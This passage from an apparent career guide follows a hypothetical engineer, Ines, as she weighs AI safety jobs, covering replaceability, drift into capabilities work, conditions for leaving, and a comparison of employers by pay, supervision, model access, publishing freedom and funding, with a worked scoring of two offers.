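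Choosing another frontier company doesn't avoid the problem. 80,000 Hours recommends judging a company by actions that require sacrifice, not by its statements. OpenAI, for example, promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, which reportedly never got access to it. Several senior members left in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Comparisons between companies also go out of date. 80,000 Hours singled out Meta for not expressing concern about catastrophic risks, but Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now seek military work that the industry once broadly prohibited.

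### Would someone else take the job anyway?

Taking a safety job does less good if the runner-up would have done most of the same work. People often use the same idea, called replaceability, to defend taking a harmful job.

Suppose a company offers Ines a job training models. If she declines, there is an 80% chance that it hires a runner-up who would do 90% as much work, and a 20% chance that the post stays empty. On average the company would then get 72% of the work she would have done. Accepting therefore adds only the other 28%, so she speeds up AI development, but by much less than her full output would suggest.

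She has to treat good jobs the same way. If she turns down a security post and it has only a 50% chance of going to a runner-up, who would do 80% as much good, then taking it adds 60% of the good she would do there. In both cases replaceability makes her effect smaller without changing whether it is good or bad, so it can't turn a harmful job into a good one.

Suppose Ines would fix ten serious faults a year in a production safety post, the runner-up would fix six, and the product would sell equally well with either of them. By taking the post, Ines adds four fixed faults a year and no extra sales. This is a good argument for a safety-minded person to take a mixed role, but it holds only if the runner-up would do the job differently, and applicants almost never know who the runner-up is.

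80,000 Hours considers "someone else would do the job anyway" a weak excuse. An offer suggests that the company expects you to do better than its next choice, and high salaries suggest that it can't easily find enough good people. 80,000 Hours also thinks that if you believe the work is harmful, there is a strong moral case against doing it, even if someone else will.

An anonymous adviser told 80,000 Hours that one extra person makes little difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so another would add only 1/6,000, while the experience might greatly improve that person's later safety work. But the people who train frontier models have far more influence than the average conference author, and even a small share of a very large harm can be serious. The experience also helps safety only if the person eventually moves to safety work.

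### How many people drift into capabilities work

There is little evidence on how many people who enter AI safety end up doing capabilities work, which aims to make models more powerful. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) described their work this way. The report lists three, including two who answered too late to count in the percentage. Two worked at Anthropic, one on the pretraining team and the other on "Alignment and pretraining". The third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, which hardly counts as leaving the field. The true number could be higher, since many alumni didn't respond.

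Clay's rough count of 30 fellows working outside the safety teams at frontier companies gives a higher share, about 4.5%. Some may work in security or policy, so the share doing capabilities work is probably lower. The fellowships could also have helped some people into capabilities work and persuaded others to leave it.

Ines needs to know how often people who join a company's safety team later move to model training, and neither figure measures that. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for safety jobs, so the move away from safety work can begin before someone starts the job. She can ask the team's manager how many people have left the team in the past two years and where they went.

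### Questions before joining and conditions for leaving

Ines writes down her questions before she knows what any company would pay her:

- What would I work on for the first six months, and who could move me to something else?
- When did this team's findings last delay or change a release, and what did that cost the company?
- How much computing power did the team ask for last year, and how much did it get?
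- Can I criticise the company publicly in my own name, and would I have to sign anything when I leave?
- If I turned this job down, what would I do instead?

A team may have to keep some details confidential, but if nobody can describe a case where safety work changed a decision, she should assume that hers won't either. She also plans to ask someone who has left the team the same questions.

Her conditions for leaving need to be things she could observe. In an interview quoted under Carlsmith's essay, Karnofsky gave his personal view of when a company should stop. He said he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would lead governments and other companies to act, or just get the company laughed at. That is reasonable, but an engineer who used the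 same test to decide when to leave could put it off forever, because she can't predict the political reaction.

Carlsmith's conditions are closer to what she needs. He would regard it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from doing the public writing he wants to do, and he hopes to admit it and go if he decides that joining was a mistake. Ines writes:

> I will start looking for another job within a month if most of my work for three months has gone into making models more capable and my manager can't say when that will end. I will do the same if the company releases a model despite reporting that it poses an unacceptable risk and its reasons don't convince me, if it stops me from giving my own views on AI policy in public, or if I wouldn't take the job again today at my old salary of £75,000.

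The second condition could easily come up. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic can call the industry-wide risk unacceptably high in its new reports and still go ahead.

She also has to be able to afford to leave. Her savings would last a year at her current spending, but only five months if she got used to spending £6,000 a month. So she plans to keep her spending near its current level and to treat any equity as worth nothing until she can sell it.

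Ines decides that she would accept the fellowship or a monitoring job, but not a job in general model training. Monitoring suits her belief that companies act only when someone shows them clear evidence. She sends her conditions to two friends, one at a safety nonprofit and one outside AI, and asks them to review the conditions with her every six months.

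## Comparing organisations and offers

Ines would accept a monitoring job at a frontier AI company, and METR and UK AISI are still on her shortlist. If two of them make offers, she may have only a week or two to choose, so she decides in advance what she wants to know about each.

The candidate first rules out jobs with dealbreakers, such as a visa she can't get, a city she won't move to or a salary she couldn't live on. For the remaining jobs, she reads what is public, asks the employer her other questions and checks the answers with former employees. She scores the jobs only after that, because a famous name could otherwise raise her opinion of everything else about a job.

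### What to find out and whom to ask

| Subject | Public information | Ask the employer | Ask former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Team leads' names and papers | Who would supervise me, how often, and how many others do they supervise? | How many of those meetings actually happened? |
| Research agenda | Papers, and who uses them | What has anyone outside done differently because of this work? | Which projects did the team drop, and why? |
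| Models and computing power | Announced agreements with AI companies | What could I use in my first month? | How long did people wait for it? |
| Freedom to publish | Past papers and posts | Who can delay or stop a paper? | What did the employer stop? |
| Funding | Announced grants and investments, some accounts | How many months will the money last at planned spending? | Did anyone lose their job when a grant ended? |
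| Turnover | Old team pages and lists of authors | How many people left this team in the past two years? | Why did they leave? |
| Pay, place and visa | Job adverts | What level would I join at, and would you sponsor me? | Did pay rise as promised? |

To find former staff, Ines can compare the names on a team's papers from two years ago with its current team page. People who left unhappy may be keener to talk, and others may have signed agreements that limit what they can say, so she should speak to two or three, including at least one whom the employer didn't suggest. Questions about facts work best, because loyalty or bitterness is less likely to affect the answer to "How many one-to-ones did you have in your last month?" than the answer to "Was your manager good?"

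### Judging a supervisor

A good way to start comparing offers is to look at each supervisor's papers. If junior colleagues are often first authors and some now lead their own projects, the supervisor probably teaches people to work independently. If the supervisor is first author on nearly every paper, juniors may spend most of their time on the supervisor's ideas.

The supervisor also needs enough time for each person. Ines can ask when the supervisor last talked a junior out of a project, and what the junior did next. She can also send her monitoring write-up before the final interview and ask what the supervisor would have done differently. She would learn much more from a proposed experiment, such as comparing sabotaged and honest logs of the same length, than from general praise.

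Supervisors also leave. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that there are few better places for someone early in their career to do advanced safety research under experienced mentors. He knows the institute well, but he was also announcing his departure and encouraging people to apply for his job. Colleagues sometimes leave as a group. Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small research group. If one person is the reason to accept a job, it makes sense to ask them how long they expect to stay and who would take over.

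### Five employers compared

The table compares an alignment job at Anthropic with jobs at METR, UK AISI, Goodfire and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute. The Turing is the closest of the five to a university group, where terms depend heavily on the professor and the grant. The salary listed for the Turing is from an AI security post it advertised in June 2026.

| | Anthropic | METR | UK AISI | Turing Institute | Goodfire |
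|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $350,000 or £250,000–270,000, plus equity | $250,000–450,000 | £65,000–145,000 | £45,505–51,465 | $200,000–400,000, plus equity |
| Models | Its own, before release | Some companies' models before release | Several companies' models before release | Ask | Ask |
| Publishing | Company decides | Publishes evaluations, sometimes with redactions | Offers opportunities to publish | Ask | Part of the job |
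| Source of money | Customers and shareholders | Mostly donations | Government | Mostly government | Investors and customers |
| Place | San Francisco or London, at least 25% in the office | Berkeley | London, sometimes other UK cities | London | San Francisco, five days a week in the office |
| Visa | Sponsors many staff | Can probably sponsor | Sponsors technical staff | Ask | Ask |

**Pay.** Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) gives the San Francisco salary, and Anthropic pays £250,000 to £270,000 for a similar post in London. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert covers five levels, and even the highest pays little more than half of what Anthropic offers. Ines, who earns £75,000, might join at the second level, which pays £85,000 to £95,000. The institute would also pay about £13,700 a year into her pension, which is 28.97% of her £47,355 base salary. The rest of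 her pay would be an allowance that doesn't count towards the pension.

Pay at nonprofits varies widely. METR pays researchers about as much as Anthropic does, excluding equity, and may pay exceptional candidates more than its advertised range. Timaeus offered $70,000 to $140,000 in 2025.

Equity is easy to overvalue. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes people who already had shares, many of whom joined when the company was worth far less. Nolan now puts Anthropic's value at $1 trillion, so shares worth $200,000 today would reach $2 million only if the company grew to $10 trillion. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, a question that is also worth answering for anyone with an offer from Goodfire.

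METR can probably sponsor an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, without entering the yearly lottery, because it is a nonprofit (METR, 2026). UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but its non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Some posts also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK.

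Goodfire expects everyone to work from its San Francisco office five days a week, except during one company-wide remote week each month. Its *Research Scientist* advert describes the pace and intensity as high, and people who burn out easily should take that literally.

**Use of the research.** METR has unusually good evidence that its research is used, because the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all credit or endorse its work. An employer's influence is more convincing when the people it influenced have acknowledged it in writing. The evidence for UK AISI is more indirect. Irving recalls that no AI company had control measures when the institute began studying them, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor their agents, though the companies might have done this anyway. He also mentions helping with the wording of an international set of safety commitments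 by AI companies, a smaller but clearer example of influence.

Past influence doesn't guarantee that the next project will matter. METR is working on a replacement for its best-known measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete, which it says is close to its limit. Ines should ask what she would be measuring in a year. Long-term research may not have changed anyone's practice yet, so applicants need a different question. Resolution says that all of its research bets could fail, so an applicant there could ask what result would make the team abandon one.

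**Model access.** Irving used to think most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, and now calls this "a bad take". He still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs very large training runs or full access to the newest models' internals. He was about to start a nonprofit when he wrote this, but the distinction is useful. An applicant can judge access by what their first two projects need, since access to unreleased models adds little if the experiments run on public ones.

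**Freedom to publish and speak.** In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Balesni believed all three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a new employee whose job includes talking to evaluators should get written rules on what they may share and who approves it.

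Leaving the companies doesn't remove the problem, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show.

**Funding and ownership.** A later version of Goodfire's *Research Scientist* advert lists over $200 million raised, up from $57 million in the older version. Neither figure shows how much is left. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, in the summer of 2026. If a frontier company bought Goodfire after Rohan joined, he would be working for a frontier company without having chosen to. He should ask what would happen to the research team and his shares in a sale.

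Government money may last longer than a grant, but ministers can change what it is for. The Alan Turing Institute, for example, used to concentrate on areas such as health and the environment. Its chief executive announced her departure after government pressure to move towards defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025).

**Turnover.** UK AISI's leadership has also changed repeatedly. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott, and suggested that this confirmed the institute's focus on national security. By late November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In October, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* invited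 interest in a research director post. The head of the equivalent US government body resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

A new director affects a junior engineer less than a new team lead does, unless the director changes the agenda. Companies can also lose people for other reasons. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raises the possibility that newly rich staff will leave after the listing. It is too early to know whether they will, so Ines should ask her prospective manager about it.

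### Scoring two offers

Suppose Ines gets two offers, one from an evaluations nonprofit and one from the monitoring team at a frontier company. Both pay enough and neither requires a visa. She scores each offer from 1 to 5 on the four factors that still differ.

The nonprofit's supervisor would meet her twice a week, and two former juniors praised the supervisor's criticism. AI companies have changed their tests because of the group's work, but the group mostly uses public models and has funding for 14 months. At the company, her manager supervises eleven other people, and the team's work is useful but narrow. She would have access to the newest models and wouldn't have to worry about funding.

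Because this would be her first research job, Ines weights supervision at 0.40, the agenda at 0.30, and model access and funding at 0.15 each.

| | Supervision | Agenda | Model access | Funding | Total with her weights | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | **3.8** | 3.25 |
| Company | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 | **4.0** |

For example, the nonprofit's 3.8 is 0.40 × 5 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 2. Both totals use the same scores, so any change in which offer ranks first comes from the weights. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement that a point of funding is worth as much as a point of supervision. With Ines's weights, a point of supervision is worth nearly three points of model access.

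She has never done research full-time, and what a good supervisor teaches her about choosing experiments will help in every later job, as will the supervisor's reference. Her first projects would use public models, and if the nonprofit closed after 14 months, she could go back to fraud detection.

The best argument against these weights is her own forecast that AI will probably do most AI research within two years. If so, she will have little time to use what she learns, and work on the newest models will be more urgent. If she moves 0.10 of the weight from supervision to model access, the company wins by 3.8 to 3.5. She keeps her original weights because poor supervision could waste much of those two years, but she can see that someone with the same beliefs might reasonably choose the company.

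A later job may call for different weights. In five years Ines might need little supervision and have questions she can answer only with unreleased models. With weights of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20, the company would win by 4.2 to 2.9. Someone whose visa depends on the job might put more weight on funding even in a first job.

She can also use the totals to decide what to check next. The nonprofit leads by only 0.2, so lowering its supervision score from 5 to 4.5 would erase the lead. Another call with a former junior could therefore change her decision, but learning that the company has more computing power couldn't, because it already has full marks for that.

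Weighted totals can hide a serious problem. If the nonprofit had money for only three months, Ines might lower its funding score from 2 to 1. That would take just 0.15 off the total, even though she could lose her job by the summer. A minimum requirement works better for risks like this. If she notices she is adjusting the weights until one employer wins, she probably already has a preference and should work out what the scores leave out.

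### Using a work trial to judge the employer

Even a short trial like METR's is long enough to see how people treat unfinished work. Ines would show someone a rough result before lunch on the first day, then note how quickly she got criticism and whether it changed what she did next. She would also ask to sit in on a research meeting to see whether junior staff disagree with the team lead and how the lead responds.

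She can ask two people separately what the team hopes to find out this year. Their answers will differ in emphasis, but if they describe different projects, the lead probably hasn't explained the agenda. Employers try to make a good impression during a trial, so it helps to work with the person who would supervise her instead of whoever is free. She should write down her scores on the way home, before an offer or a salary can influence them.

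UK AISI doesn't list a work trial among its hiring stages. An applicant who gets an offer without a trial can ask to spend an hour working on a real problem with their future supervisor, and half an hour talking with a junior team member without the manager there.

### Asking for more time

It is normal to ask for more time on an offer, and easier for the employer to agree if the request includes a date and a reason. If the nonprofit's offer arrived first, Ines could write:

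> Thank you for the offer. I'm very interested, especially in the work on monitoring. I have a final interview elsewhere on 10 May and would like to compare the two jobs. Could I give you an answer by Friday 14 May? In the meantime, could you put me in touch with someone who has left the team?

She should tell the company about her deadline on the same day, since it may be able to bring the interview forward. If the nonprofit can't wait, she can ask why. It may have a second candidate who also has to answer another employer, which is a fair reason for a short deadline. An employer that won't give her even a weekend or explain why probably hopes she won't compare offers.

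Ines shouldn't invent a rival offer, because people who hire in this field often know one another. She also shouldn't accept one job and keep interviewing for another, because the nonprofit may turn away its second choice as soon as she says yes. Before resigning from her current job, she needs a signed contract, written answers on supervision and publishing, and the result of any security check. UK AISI can't appoint anyone until they pass one.

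### Warning signs

An advert that doesn't name a supervisor is no cause for concern, particularly at a company like Goodfire, which chooses a team for each researcher during the interviews. The employer should be able to name a supervisor by the time it makes an offer. If it can't, Ines can ask it to choose one before she signs. If it won't, and this would be her first research job, she should turn the offer down.

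Even when research is hard to explain, the people doing it should be able to describe what they are testing and what would show that they were wrong. If everyone Ines meets talks about why AI safety matters but nobody can describe the next experiment, she would probably spend her first months trying to work out what the job is.

Funding for less than a year is also a warning sign, and an organisation that plans to grow may run out of money sooner than its current spending suggests. A nonprofit with $12 million that spends $1 million a month has enough for a year, but if its monthly spending doubles steadily over that year, the money will run out in about nine months. Small nonprofits often depend on yearly grants, so Ines would worry less if the same funder had renewed several times and the director could tell her when the next decision was due. With savings that would last her a year, she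 could take that risk, but someone who would have to leave the country if the job ended probably shouldn't.
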